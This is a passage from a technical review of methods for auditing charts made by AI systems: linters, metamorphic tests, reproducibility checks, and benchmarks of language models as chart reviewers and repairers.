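| Linter, recovered metadata | Real | 63.1 | 20.4 | 36.1 | 6.6 |
| Trained classifier | Real | 74.6 | 92.0 | 60.9 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Real | 84.5 | 94.3 | 79.6 | 53.6 |
| o3 | Real | 86.6 | 90.1 | 80.0 | 58.8 |

On synthetic charts, the linter's alarms are almost always correct, but it misses about half of the misleading charts. It beats o3 by only one point in F1, because o3 finds more misleading charts but raises more false alarms. On real charts, the linter's precision is only 63.1%. Flagging charts at random would give about 69%, because 69% of them are misleading. The linter flagged 20.4% of the misleading charts, but many of those alarms named misleaders that weren't there. Only 7.8% of the misleading charts were flagged solely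 for misleaders they contained.

The other models did worse than GPT-4.1 and o3. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which had the highest F1 of the open-weight models, named exactly the right misleaders in 26.5% of misleading real charts. When asked to draw a box around the misleading part of a chart, it averaged only 13.1% overlap with the boxes humans drew.

### Why the ranking reverses

Some of the linter's errors come from recovering the chart's metadata. DePlot was trained on matplotlib charts with a limited range of axis designs, so it reads similar charts well. Real charts vary much more, and some are photographs of screens or printed pages. When DePlot misreads a tick, the linter's result can be wrong even if its rule is correct.

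The mix of faults also contributes to the drop. The six types the linter checks for make up about 69% of the misleaders in the synthetic charts, but only about 28% in the real ones. At most 22.3% of the real charts contain any of the six, so even with flawless metadata the rules could correctly identify no more than about a third of the misleading charts. The team couldn't measure how much of the drop comes from each cause, because true metadata doesn't exist for the real charts.

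The synthetic charts are also harder for the multimodal models. The team examined 30 of GPT-4.1's errors on each dataset. On synthetic charts, 14 errors came from misreading the axes, often long ones with many ticks, compared with two on real charts. The most common error on real charts was misapplying a misleader's definition, which happened 14 times. For example, GPT-4.1 reported a dual axis because a chart had several lines. Another ten errors came from misjudging the size of bars or slices.

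An overseer who can demand a chart's specification doesn't have to extract metadata from an image. The axis range, for example, is in the text, or the overseer can run the code and get it from the plotting library. Extraction was the step that failed on real charts, so without it a linter is worth running on every AI-generated chart to look for the faults its rules cover. Charts that pass still need another check, because more than four in ten of the synthetic charts that the linter passed were misleading, even when it had the true metadata.

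The 99.7% precision may not carry over to other code, because the team tuned the rules for precision on charts from the same generator. As written, the rule against truncated axes would flag every chart whose vertical axis starts above zero, including many sensible line charts and any chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, which cannot start at zero. A chart with Celsius on one side and Fahrenheit on the other would count as having a dual axis.

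### Misleaders that axis rules cannot reach

Six of Misviz's 12 types are outside the linter's rules, including the two most common ones:

| Misleader | Share of real charts | What a rule would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation: sizes don't match the printed values | 32.6% | Drawn sizes and value labels |
| 3D effects | 14.0% | Drawing style |
| Pie chart of things that aren't parts of a whole | 6.2% | The values and what they count |
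| Continuous quantity cut into a few map colours | 1.9% | Colour scale and data |
| Line chart used for unsuitable data | 1.8% | Mark type and column type |
| Axis range too wide or too narrow | 1.1% | What size of change matters |

Someone with the full specification and data has much of this information. A rule can compare the mark type with the column type, or add up the slices of a pie. It is also harder to misrepresent data by accident in a declarative language. The renderer calculates the length of each bar from the data, so with an ordinary scale that starts at zero, the bars and labels disagree only if the author takes the labels from another column or types them in, and a linter can check for both.

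An inappropriate axis range is harder for a linter to detect, because the right range depends on the subject. A one-degree rise is small for a day's weather but large for the planet's average temperature. Pie charts can present the same difficulty. If a survey let people choose several answers, the slices may overlap even when the total is 100%.

The 12 types come from a taxonomy of 74 and account for 62.3% of the cases in the collection behind that taxonomy. Misviz leaves out rare types and those that confuse readers without distorting the data. It also excludes faults that can only be detected with knowledge of the subject, such as showing US Democrats in red and Republicans in blue, and charts that break no design rule but support a false claim.

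Some faults appear only in the rendered chart. Moritz and colleagues give the example of overlapping marks, which Draco's description doesn't capture. A scatter plot may be clear with 50 points but a solid block with 50,000, even though the two specifications differ only in their data.

### Who decides the rules

A linter's verdict reflects the judgement of whoever wrote its rules, and experienced people disagree even about the best-known rule, that bars should start at zero. FlowingData's *Bar Chart Baselines Start at Zero* treats this rule as firm and gives the example of a father who is 70 inches tall and a son who is 35. If the bars start at 35 inches, the son's bar disappears, and the lie factor is infinite. But some participants in VizLinter's study rejected the rule.

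Choosing weights for the rules requires further judgement. In *Draco 2*, Yang, Gyarmati and colleagues (2023) compared the original Draco with its successor on 100 pairs of charts. With their default rules and weights, the two versions agreed on which chart was better in 86 pairs. In the other 14, the newer version's choice matched that of the participants in the study that supplied the pairs. But they warn that even slight changes to the weights can produce very different results. An organisation that audits charts by adding up the weights of the rules they break would have to justify the weights as well as the rules, so separate warnings for each rule are easier to defend.

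Sinnona, Bonás and colleagues note in *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Rules?* (2026) that experts have to write and debug each new Draco constraint by hand, which is one reason to try using language models to read specifications. The work is manageable for a company with its own standards. Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, adapted VizLinter for a business tool with over 100,000 users and added its internal design guidelines.

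Fixed rules also take little account of a chart's purpose. McNutt, Stone and Heer (2025), in *Mixing Linters with GUIs*, criticise existing linters for ignoring context and for giving obvious, even annoying, advice to people who don't need it. Crisan and McNutt (2025), in *Linting is People!*, explore using human judgement as a kind of linter, because checking charts requires a broader view than checking program code.

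People may also reject a correction after someone has explained the fault. *Why Change My Design* (Lo, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of explanation on 125 people recruited online. Participants accepted just over 60% of the proposed changes, and no kind of explanation was significantly more persuasive than the others. An organisation that wants certain rules to bind an AI system therefore has to block charts that break them and let a person other than the chart's author approve exceptions.

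## Checking a specification against its data and its rendered result

A linter that reads only the specification returns the same result whatever data the chart contains. But a specification that works well with one dataset can mislead with another. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) gives an example based on countries' energy use from 2000 to 2012. A line chart of the yearly total rises gradually until 2011 and then drops sharply. The drop appears only because the table has far fewer records for 2012 than for earlier years, so that year's total leaves out many countries. If the analyst plots the average instead, energy use appears to jump in 2012, because the only countries with figures for that year belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that use more energy. Neither specification contains a fault that a design rule would catch.

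McNutt and colleagues call such a chart a *visualization mirage*. At a glance it supports some message, but a closer look at the chart, its data or the analysis behind it casts serious doubt on that message.

A smaller case shows how little the picture may reveal. Suppose an AI system charts the average price of homes sold in two districts, X and Y. The prices below are in thousands of dollars:

| | Sales in X | Sales in Y | Average in X | Average in Y |
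|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 290, 300, 300, 310 | 390, 400, 400, 410 | 300 | 400 |
| Dataset 2 | 290, 300, 300, 310 | 280, 280, 280, 760 | 300 | 400 |

The specification draws the same two bars from either dataset. A reader who concludes that homes in Y usually cost more would be right about dataset 1 but wrong about dataset 2. In dataset 2, three of the four homes in Y cost less than every home in X, and a single expensive sale accounts for the whole difference between the bars.

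### Metamorphic testing

Software testers usually compare a program's output with a known correct answer, but nobody has a correct picture to compare with a chart of new data. *Metamorphic testing* avoids this problem by changing the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. McNutt and colleagues describe how researchers tested compilers for graphics programs by adding code that would never run and checking whether the image changed. It should have stayed the same, and the researchers found over 60 bugs in commercial graphics systems by looking for images that changed.

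In the notation of the formula A = R(S, D, E), a metamorphic test of a chart checks whether

R(S, α(D), E) ≈ ω(R(S, D, E))

where α is the change to the data, ω is the change that the tester expects in the picture, and ≈ stands for whatever standard of sameness the tester chooses. McNutt and colleagues built four tests for Vega-Lite charts. In all of them ω is "no change".

Their *bootstrap* test resamples the rows behind each bar, drawing the same number at random with replacement, so some rows can appear several times and others not at all. The chart passes a draw if the bars stay in the same order by height. The test repeats this 100 times and counts the passes.

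In dataset 2, a draw of four sales from Y leaves out the expensive one with probability (3/4)⁴ = 81/256, or 32%. Y's average is then 280, while X's is at least 290, so the order reverses. If the draw includes the expensive sale at least once, Y's average is at least 400 and the order holds. About 32 of the 100 redrawn charts therefore show the reverse of the original order. With dataset 1, no redrawn chart can reverse the order, because the cheapest home in Y cost more than the most expensive in X.

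The *contract records* test checks for bars that rest on too few rows. It finds the bar with the fewest rows, then randomly draws that many rows, without replacement, from each of the other bars. Suppose district X had eight sales, four at 150 and four at 450, and district Y had two, both at 400. The bars show the averages, 300 for X and 400 for Y. The test can draw two of X's eight sales in 28 ways. In six of these, both sales are at 450, which makes X's bar taller than Y's. The order therefore reverses in 21% of draws, so two sales are too few to rank the districts.

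The bootstrap test would show little sign of this problem. Every draw from Y averages 400, and X's average exceeds that only if at least seven of the eight drawn sales are 450, which has a probability of 9/256, or 3.5%. An auditor should therefore run both tests.

The other two tests shuffle the rows and randomly reassign values to categories. Shuffling the rows should leave the image's pixels unchanged, apart from small differences below a threshold. If it doesn't, some marks are probably hiding others. Reassigning the values destroys any real pattern, so if the bars hardly change, the original difference between them may be noise.

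McNutt and colleagues tried three of the tests on 600 simulated datasets, each with two bars. They varied the gap between the averages, the number of rows, the number of outliers and the spread of the values. In general, the bar heights became less stable under the bootstrap and contract records tests as the data problems grew worse. This is good evidence that the tests respond to fragile data. But the team set no alarm threshold, so the experiment doesn't measure precision or recall. It also included no real charts or readers.

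The tests also need the individual rows. In the home-sales chart with 15,509 and 16,303 sales, each bar comes from a single row, so every bootstrap draw returns the same chart. The same happens if an AI system calculates averages first and puts only the results in the specification. To run these tests, an overseer has to ask for the row-level data and a specification that calculates the averages from it.

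A failed test also needs interpretation. If the four sales in dataset 2 were the only ones in Y that year, the average price there really was 400. The warning then applies to anyone who uses the chart to guess what the next home will cost.

### Comparing computed statistics with a plot

A system published in 2026 looks for similar problems with a language model instead of resampling. In Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?*, the system, EDAgent, receives a dataset and a question and writes a report in these steps:

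1. A language model writes code to compute statistics, and the system runs it.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 summarises the results and lists what could make each one misleading, such as an outlier or a very small group.
3. The system draws charts that would reveal those problems.
4. GPT-5.1 looks at the charts and decides whether to retain, qualify or reconsider each interpretation.

In one case the code calculated a correlation of −0.34 between the horsepower of passenger cars and their sales. The scatter plot showed one car far from the rest, a Dodge Viper with about 450 horsepower and low sales. EDAgent kept the number but added that the correlation might depend on this car. It did not recompute the correlation without the Viper, because it cannot start a new calculation in response to what a chart shows. A bootstrap would have estimated how much the result depended on that one row.

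EDAgent examines whether a statistic is a fair summary. It assumes that the statistic is right and, despite the paper's title, doesn't verify that a chart shows the numbers correctly. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a generated chart can plot the wrong subset of the data and that the model can misread the chart.

The EDAgent team tested the system on 87 public datasets and had GPT-5.1 score each report once on six criteria. Of the reports, 93.1% got full marks for using charts to check statistics and 87.4% for factual accuracy, but only 52.9% for warning about problems in the data. GPT-5.1 had helped produce the reports it scored, and it was given only a sample of information about the data. The team didn't compare EDAgent with a competing system or collect human ratings. They also didn't plant any known errors, so an overseer can't tell from the scores how many misleading statistics the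 system would catch.

### What a picture leaves out

Checking the picture against the data requires having the data, since rendering often discards part of it. Take these two sets of nine values:

- 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5
- 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5

A box plot draws a box between the quartiles, a line at the median, and whiskers to the extremes, with any outliers as separate points. If the quartiles are the third and seventh values, both sets have quartiles of 2 and 4, a median of 3, and whiskers ending at 1 and 5. Their box plots are identical, although the first set clusters around 3 and the second has only one value there.

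Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *What You See Is What You Get*, identify this kind of loss in five types of chart:

| Chart | What the image determines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Box plot | Median, quartiles, whiskers, outliers | The remaining values |
| Histogram | Count or share in each bin | Where values lie within a bin |
| Pie chart | Each slice's share | The absolute amounts |
| 3D scatter plot | Each point's position on the page | Its depth along the line of sight |
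| Contour plot | The lines | The values between them |

The loss matters for *chart-to-code* models, which write plotting code that reproduces an image. Developers usually train them on images paired with the scripts that drew them. A box plot's script typically contains the raw values, so the training pushes the model to produce numbers that can't be read from the image. Niu and colleagues examined 200 pie charts and 200 histograms from two training collections and found this problem in the scripts for 183 of the pie charts and 174 of the histograms.

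Their remedy, *observation-aligned supervision*, rewrites the scripts to contain only what can be determined from the image, such as quartiles instead of raw values. In a controlled experiment, they trained one model on the original scripts and another on the rewritten ones, using the same images. Scores for recovering visible values rose from 73% to 96% for histograms, from 79% to almost 100% for box plots, and from 83% to 92% for pie charts. Much of the gain for box plots came from a drop in the number of scripts that failed to run. On box plots where both models' code ran, the model trained on the original scripts already scored 96%.

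The method did not help everywhere. On contour plots generated by a short formula, a model trained to write such formulas always produced code that ran, while the model trained to trace the visible lines did so only 61% of the time and did worse overall.

Better training cannot recover the values that a box plot omits. If a model returns code with raw values for a box plot, it has made those values up, even if the code reproduces the image perfectly.

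### Recovering code from an image

*De-rendering* recovers a specification, and sometimes the data, from an image. It is an option when an AI system or a publisher supplies only the picture, but how well it works depends heavily on the chart. *RealChart2Code* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could reproduce 1,016 complex charts of real data, many with several panels. Each copy was scored out of 16, with up to two points for each of eight criteria. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 9.0. Its code failed to run for 18% of the charts, which counted as zero, so the rest averaged about 11. The same model scored 96 out of 100 on an older benchmark of simpler charts.

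Code that resembles the original can still draw a poor copy. *From Charts to Code* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared both the code and the resulting images. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 80 out of 100 when a program compared the properties of the plots its code created, but only 44 when a language model compared the pictures. The models tested have since been superseded, and newer ones probably make better copies.

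One way to improve code that reproduces an image is to render it, compare the result with the target and revise the code. In *ViCo*, Duan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this. After each attempt, the model lists the visible differences and their likely causes, then rewrites the code. The team rejected training examples in which the new code ignored the list, a common failing of earlier systems. The trained model's code ran more than 95% of the time. But the team treated the original code and data as hidden, and rewarded the model only for how closely its image matched the target.

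A perfect match can even hide a fault. Given the home-sales chart without its axis labels, a de-rendering model would reasonably return code that plots 509 and 1,303 sales on an axis starting at zero. That code would reproduce the image exactly and pass a linter's baseline rule, although the original specification breaks that rule.

Bonás, Sinnona and colleagues (2026), in *De-rendering, Reasoning, and Repairing Charts with Vision-Language Models*, built a full system for reviewing charts through recovered code. One model converts a chart image into Python, and a second uses that code to suggest design improvements. For 1,000 charts, the system made 10,452 suggestions, which the team sorted into ten groups, such as axis formatting and colour accessibility. They did not check whether the suggestions were correct. They also report that the first model performs poorly on charts from scanned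 documents and publications, which are the most likely to come without code. Misviz's linter had a similar problem when it relied on axis metadata recovered from real images.

De-rendering is therefore useful for reading visible settings, such as a labelled axis range, from a chart whose specification is unavailable. It does not replace the original specification, which an organisation can require when it commissions charts from an AI system.

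### Defaults, versions and faulty renderers

An auditor with the right specification and data can still see a different chart from the one the user saw, because the environment also affects the result. This Python line plots the home sales without giving an axis range:

```python
ax.plot([2015, 2016], [15509, 16303])
```

Matplotlib 2.0 changed many of the defaults that apply to such code (Matplotlib, 2017). According to *Changes to the default style*, the library used to set the axis limits to round numbers that enclosed the data, which here could be 15,500 and 16,400. It now extends the data range by 5% at each end, so the axis runs from about 15,469 to 16,343.

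That difference is slight, but the same release also changed the default colours for heat maps from a blue-to-red scale to a purple-to-yellow one. Suppose an AI system wrote "the red areas had the most sales" beside a map drawn with the old version. If someone redraws the map with the new version, the map will have no red areas.

Settings can also come from the program that displays a chart. The *Config* page for Vega, the software that Vega-Lite uses to draw its charts, shows how to switch number formats to German. A label for 15,509 sales then reads 15.509, which an American reader could take for about fifteen and a half. An author can guard against most outside settings by including their own in the specification, since these take precedence, but the displaying program can still override number formats. For dates, Vega-Lite offers a scale in Coordinated Universal Time, which doesn't depend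 on the viewer's time zone.

A chart can also change after the audit if its specification gives a web address for the data instead of containing the rows, because whoever controls that address can change the data. A script that plots a random sample of rows will pick different ones each time it runs unless it sets a fixed *seed*, the number from which the computer generates its random choices.

The renderer may also be wrong. *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Data Visualization Libraries* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) examined 564 bugs that users had reported and developers had fixed in five plotting libraries. About 40% of the bugs produced incorrect or inaccurate plots. In one case, the R library ggplot2 drew a heat map of 53,940 diamonds by price and weight, and gave many cells the wrong shade of blue. The code and data were both correct, but a seller could have drawn false conclusions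 from the plot about which diamonds were most common.

These figures describe the kinds of bug that occur, not how often a chart is wrong. Lu and colleagues also tested whether models that read images could spot the incorrect plots. The models caught between 29% and 57% of them, depending on the prompt, and more information did not always help. McNutt and colleagues assumed that the renderer works correctly, so they did not design their metamorphic tests to catch such bugs.

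### Establishing that the specification produced the artifact

Auditing a specification reveals little about a chart that was made from a different one. An AI system might revise its code after saving the auditor's copy, or a person might edit the image. To rule this out, the auditor needs to hold every input constant and redraw the chart from the specification.

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. The check could run as follows:

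1. The producer saves the specification, the data, the exact versions of the software and fonts, and settings such as the time zone, number format and random seed.
2. The producer records a hash of each of these files and of the finished chart.
3. The auditor confirms that the files match their hashes, then checks the specification and data.
4. The auditor draws the chart on a separate machine with no internet connection, so that no outside data can enter.
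5. The auditor compares the new chart with the one that users received.

The hashes alone do not show that the chart came from the specification, because a producer could record correct hashes for a sound specification and an image from another source. Only the redrawing in step 4 tests that connection. Hashes also cannot show whether someone altered the figures before saving the data file.

If the two image files have the same hash, the comparison is finished. If the hashes differ, the cause may be harmless, such as a creation date inside the file or slightly different smoothing of the edges of letters. The auditor can then compare pixels. Niu and colleagues compared pixels for 15,000 pairs of scripts that described the same 3D scatter plots in different ways, and confirmed that the images matched. Pixel comparison is therefore practical when one team controls the environment.

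Allowing a small percentage of pixels to differ is riskier, because changing 15,509 to 15.509 or deleting a minus sign affects only a few pixels. Having the renderer produce a vector image is safer, because the image stores text and shapes as text and coordinates, which can be compared directly. For a deployed cloud system, the auditor would have to repeat the comparison over time because the system can change.

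Software distributors have a similar problem. Experts can inspect a program's source code, but users run a compiled file that someone could have tampered with. In a *reproducible build*, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, so independent groups can confirm that a distributed file came from that source. But a match does not show that the tools work correctly. If the producer and auditor both use the faulty version of ggplot2, they will get the same wrong heat map.

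*Translation validation* catches errors that a tool introduces. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed it in 1998 as an alternative to proving that a compiler always works. A separate program checks each compiled file against its source. An auditor can do the same for a chart by calculating where the marks should be and comparing the results with their positions in a vector image. In the home-sales chart, the bars should be about 102 and 261 pixels tall. If they are, the renderer has followed the specification, but the linter is still needed to catch the specification's own fault of starting the axis at 15,000.

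## Language models as chart reviewers, given code, image or both

A linter can check only the rules that someone has written for it, but a language model can review a chart against rules in plain English or without any stated rules. It can read the specification, the image or both. An overseer who uses a model has to decide what to show it and whether it may correct a chart or only report faults.

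### Adding the image to the specification

Sinnona, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Principles?*, tested models on rules from Draco, the constraint system for charts. They used 57 of Draco's 206 rules, and a program can check all 57 from the specification alone. They generated 2,000 synthetic Vega-Lite specifications and had a solver label each one with the rules it broke. The charts contain 12,858 violations, an average of more than six each. They then paraphrased the rules in plain English, gave each model the list, the specification and up to 50 rows of data, and asked it to name the broken rules.

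They scored the answers by *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose 16 charts break a rule, and a model flags ten charts, eight of them correctly. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. If 200 of the 2,000 charts break a rule, a model that flags every chart has perfect recall but a precision of 0.1, so its F1 is only 0.18. The team calculated F1 for each rule and averaged the results, so that rare rules count as much as common ones.

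| Model | Synthetic, text | Synthetic, text and image | Real, text | Real, text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.678 | 0.716 | 0.743 | 0.778 |
| GPT-4o | 0.529 | 0.564 | 0.654 | 0.657 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.324 | 0.319 | 0.448 | 0.460 |
| Llava 13B | 0.174 | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.184 |

The real charts came from public code repositories. The team could translate only 307 of the 1,981 into Draco's notation, and together these broke only 16 of the 57 rules, so the higher scores partly reflect an easier test.

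Adding the image made little difference. Gemini's gain on synthetic charts was 0.038, slightly less than the standard deviation of its scores with the image (0.041). A small gain is to be expected, because the team kept only rules that can be checked from the specification. An image should help more with faults those rules don't cover, such as overlapping marks. No condition gave the models the image alone, so the study measures what an image adds to the text but can't show whether models review charts better from the image or the text.

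The solver that labelled the charts would score 1.0 on this test by definition, so an overseer who has a rule in formal notation should run the solver. Language models would be more useful for rules that nobody has formalised, but this kind of test can't measure how well they apply such rules, because no solver can supply the right answers.

Sinnona and colleagues also asked models to correct one named violation in each of 1,827 specifications, changing as little as possible. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed the named violation in 94.3% of cases and the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B in 86.3%. The team concluded that models are better at correcting faults than at detecting them, but the two tasks are not equally hard, because the correction prompt named the fault while detection required picking it out of a list of 57. The solver checked only whether the named violation was gone, so a model could succeed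 by deleting the offending part of the chart. Neither model could consistently fix one violation without affecting other rules.

### Reviewing the image alone

*LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested models using only images. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did better than people on a test of reading charts. The models then reviewed 2,855 misleading charts and 285 corrected ones, with a neutrally worded prompt to list any misleading elements. On the corrected charts, Claude reported 250 misleaders that weren't there, GPT-5.2 reported 418 and Gemini 625, or between 0.9 and 2.2 false alarms per chart. The most common complaint across the models was that something was too small, which is partly a matter of taste. A model can evidently read values off charts well without being a reliable judge of whether they mislead.

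Models can also misread deceptive charts. In *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) built 800 pairs of charts. The two charts in each pair show the same data, but one has a deceptive design. They asked models ordinary questions about the charts without hinting that anything might be wrong. When the vertical axis of a line chart was inverted, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a moderate rise as a moderate fall.

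The team then had the models extract a structured description of each chart before answering. This cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's *deception score*, which measures how far the misleading version of a chart shifts a model's answers, from 0.099 to 0.024. Most other models also improved, but generally by less. Turning the picture into text seems to protect a model from some of its distortions. An overseer who has the original specification can skip the extraction, which was unreliable on Misviz's real charts.

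### Describing the expected trend

A reviewer that has both code and image can let what it knows from the text override what the image shows. *Bluffbench*, a test from the data-science software company Posit, measures this. Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, secretly altered well-known datasets before asking models to plot them. In a table of cars, they replaced each car's horsepower h with

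h′ = (largest horsepower in the table) − h

With every relationship to horsepower reversed, the plot showed fuel efficiency rising as horsepower rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the plotting code, received the image and reported that efficiency fell.

None of the three described more than about 12% of such plots correctly. They did better, scoring between 50% and 65%, in a more realistic condition that used invented datasets whose column names merely suggested a relationship. In one of these datasets, exam scores were unrelated to hours of study except for a sudden jump between 20 and 25 hours.

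In the horsepower example, the code correctly plots the columns it names and the image correctly shows the altered data. The error is in the model's description, so a review of the code would not find it. A reviewer has to compare the description with the image or the data. A program could do that here by calculating the correlation, which would be positive.

Altman and Couch (2026), in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, investigated whether poor vision was to blame. They used plain plots with uninformative column names such as x and y, and compared models that had written the plotting code with models that saw only the image:

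| Model | Wrote the code and saw the image | Saw only the image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% |

The models could therefore detect the patterns well enough from the images, and the code gave them no clear advantage. But none of these plots contradicted the models' priors, so the comparison is weak evidence about harder cases.

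Altman and Couch also had a second copy of the model, which could not see the conversation, describe the plot while ignoring its labels. Its descriptions of the altered datasets were fairly accurate, but the main model usually doubted or ignored them. An overseer could still use these independent descriptions if a person or a program compared them with the main model's account. Having the model first write itself a note about the visible pattern raised accuracy to 92% on the invented datasets but did not help with the famous ones.

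Newer models have largely overcome the original trick. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, 2026) reports that the best score on the altered datasets rose from 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, to 33% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 73% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Most of Fable's failures were on questions that a safety filter had passed to an older model. Couch and Altman warn that newer models may recognise the test from their training data.

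Posit (2026) followed this with a harder test, bluffbench2, in which the model works through a longer and messier analysis session before drawing the plot it is tested on. The data contain realistic faults, such as a stuck sensor, a bad join between tables, or missing values filled in along a straight line. A model gets full marks for mentioning the fault unprompted and half marks for mentioning it when asked what it sees. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest score, 16%.

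Posit cautions that the faults are subtle and that models consistently reported slightly more obvious versions, so this result doesn't mean the models read plots badly in general. The models sometimes added a fitted line to the plot without being asked, and were then much less likely to notice the fault. An overseer who wants a model to look for odd data should therefore have it draw the raw points first.

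### Finding and repairing faults in code

An AI system that reviews a chart may also be able to change it. Liu, Kahirov and colleagues (2026), in *VisAudit*, tested models in this setting with 1,900 flawed charts and 300 correct ones. They made the flawed charts by inserting one to three flaws into the plotting code of sound charts. The ten kinds of flaw include wrong titles, swapped legend labels, altered values and missing series. The model gets the chart image, its code, the data table and a written summary of what the chart should show. The table and summary are always correct. The model can edit the code, run it and look at the result any number of times, and it decides when to stop.

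A program then compares the new chart with the original. A repair counts as full only if every property that the flaws changed, such as a label or a plotted value, is back to what it was. A separate score records whether everything else stayed the same. In the results below, all figures are percentages:

| Model | Full repair, flaw not named | Full repair, flaw named | Rest of chart intact, flaw not named | Correct charts left alone |
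|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.4 | 68.0 | 79.0 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.6 | 63.1 | 74.1 | 63.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39.7 | 57.1 | 50.3 | 34.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36.8 | 56.7 | 59.2 | 32.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.8 | 63.1 | 69.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 27.7 | 60.2 | 66.7 | 72.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 25.1 | 35.1 | 37.8 | 33.0 |

Naming the flaw more than doubled the number of full repairs by Claude and Qwen, so much of their difficulty was in finding it. The effect of naming varied by flaw. Among charts with a single flaw, Qwen restored a missing legend 75% of the time when told about it and 15% when not. Gemini corrected a wrong chart type 52.5% of the time when told and 40% when not, so much of the difficulty with that flaw was in repairing it. Additional flaws also made full repair less likely. Without being told the flaws, Gemini fully repaired 60.5% of charts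 with one flaw and 39.7% of those with three.

The last column of the table should be read with the repair rates, since a model that never edited anything would leave every correct chart alone. Qwen comes closest to that behavior, with the best score on correct charts but few full repairs.

False alarms matter more when most charts are correct. Suppose an organisation produces 1,000 charts, of which 100 are flawed, and lets Gemini edit them without telling it which ones are flawed. In VisAudit's test of this kind of editing, Gemini fully repaired 48.2% of flawed charts, left 64% of correct ones alone and kept every measured property of 79.3% of correct ones. At those rates, it would fully repair about 48 charts but edit the code of 324 correct ones, changing at least one measured property in about 186 of those. Having the model report faults without editing would prevent this damage, although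 someone would still have to deal with the false alarms.

In VisAudit, "axis truncation" means that an axis limit cuts off at least one data value, not that the axis starts above zero, as it does in the home-sales chart. The home-sales axis includes both sales figures, so it would not count as truncated. If it stopped at 16,000, below the 2016 figure, it would count as truncated, and extending it to 16,500 would count as a repair even though the bars would still start at 15,000. Gemma's 85% success rate on this flaw is therefore not evidence that it can detect non-zero baselines.

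### What the code, the summary and the data contribute

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on two models, removing one input at a time and without naming the flaws:

| Input removed | Gemma: full repair | Gemma: rest intact | Qwen: full repair | Qwen: rest intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 50.3% | 27.7% | 66.7% |
| Code | 9.4% | 0.9% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Summary | 13.1% | 61.1% | 9.4% | 64.7% |
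| Data table | 38.8% | 57.5% | 24.5% | 77.7% |

Removing the code makes charts harder to repair and may also make faults harder to find, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop comes from each. Without the code, a model has to write a new script that redraws the entire chart. It might correctly notice that two legend labels are swapped, then lose credit because its new chart words one of them differently. Models working without the code left the rest of the chart intact in fewer than 1% of cases. A cleaner test would ask the models to list the faults with and without the code, then give all of them the code for the repair.

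*Coding with Eyes* (2026), a study of programs with graphical interfaces, separates the effect of images on finding bugs from their effect on fixing them. A system that worked only from text completed 24.79% of its tasks. Letting it look at the screen while finding bugs raised this to 27.64%, and also giving it a screenshot while fixing them raised it to 28.29%. Images therefore helped more with finding bugs than with fixing them, although both gains were small and interfaces differ from charts.

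The summary's large effect shows the value of a statement of intent, but VisAudit's design probably exaggerates the effect. For wrong titles, the benchmark included only charts whose summaries gave the original title word for word, and a full repair has to restore that title. Without the summary, a model could detect a wrong title but have no way to recover the exact wording. The summaries also have a median length of 285 words, far more than most people write when they ask for a chart.

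Removing the data table did little harm, probably because the scripts contain the plotted data and the summaries describe it. The result doesn't apply to scripts that load their data from a file. It also doesn't apply to faults in the data itself, since VisAudit's tables are correct by design.

### Overediting and false approval

A model's review can also make a good chart worse. Yang (2026), in *When Visual Critique Helps and Hurts*, studied a system that writes plotting code, looks at the resulting figure and revises it. Yang compared two versions of the reviewing model, both given the code, the user's request and the image. One gave free-form advice. The other had to describe the figure and where it didn't match the request, then say what to fix and what to keep.

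On 100 plotting tasks, the structured version raised the average score out of 100 for all three models that Yang tested:

| Model | Free-form critique | Structured critique | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.02 | 78.43 | 8.41 | 5.28 to 11.58 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.93 | 80.11 | 1.18 | −1.57 to 3.73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.87 | 77.49 | 0.62 | −1.24 to 2.75 |

Only Gemini's gain is clearly distinguishable from zero. It was about the same size on 70 tasks that Yang had not looked at while developing the prompt, and with a judge from another company. However, all the judges were language models. The comparison is also between two kinds of critique, so it doesn't show how much either improves on no critique.

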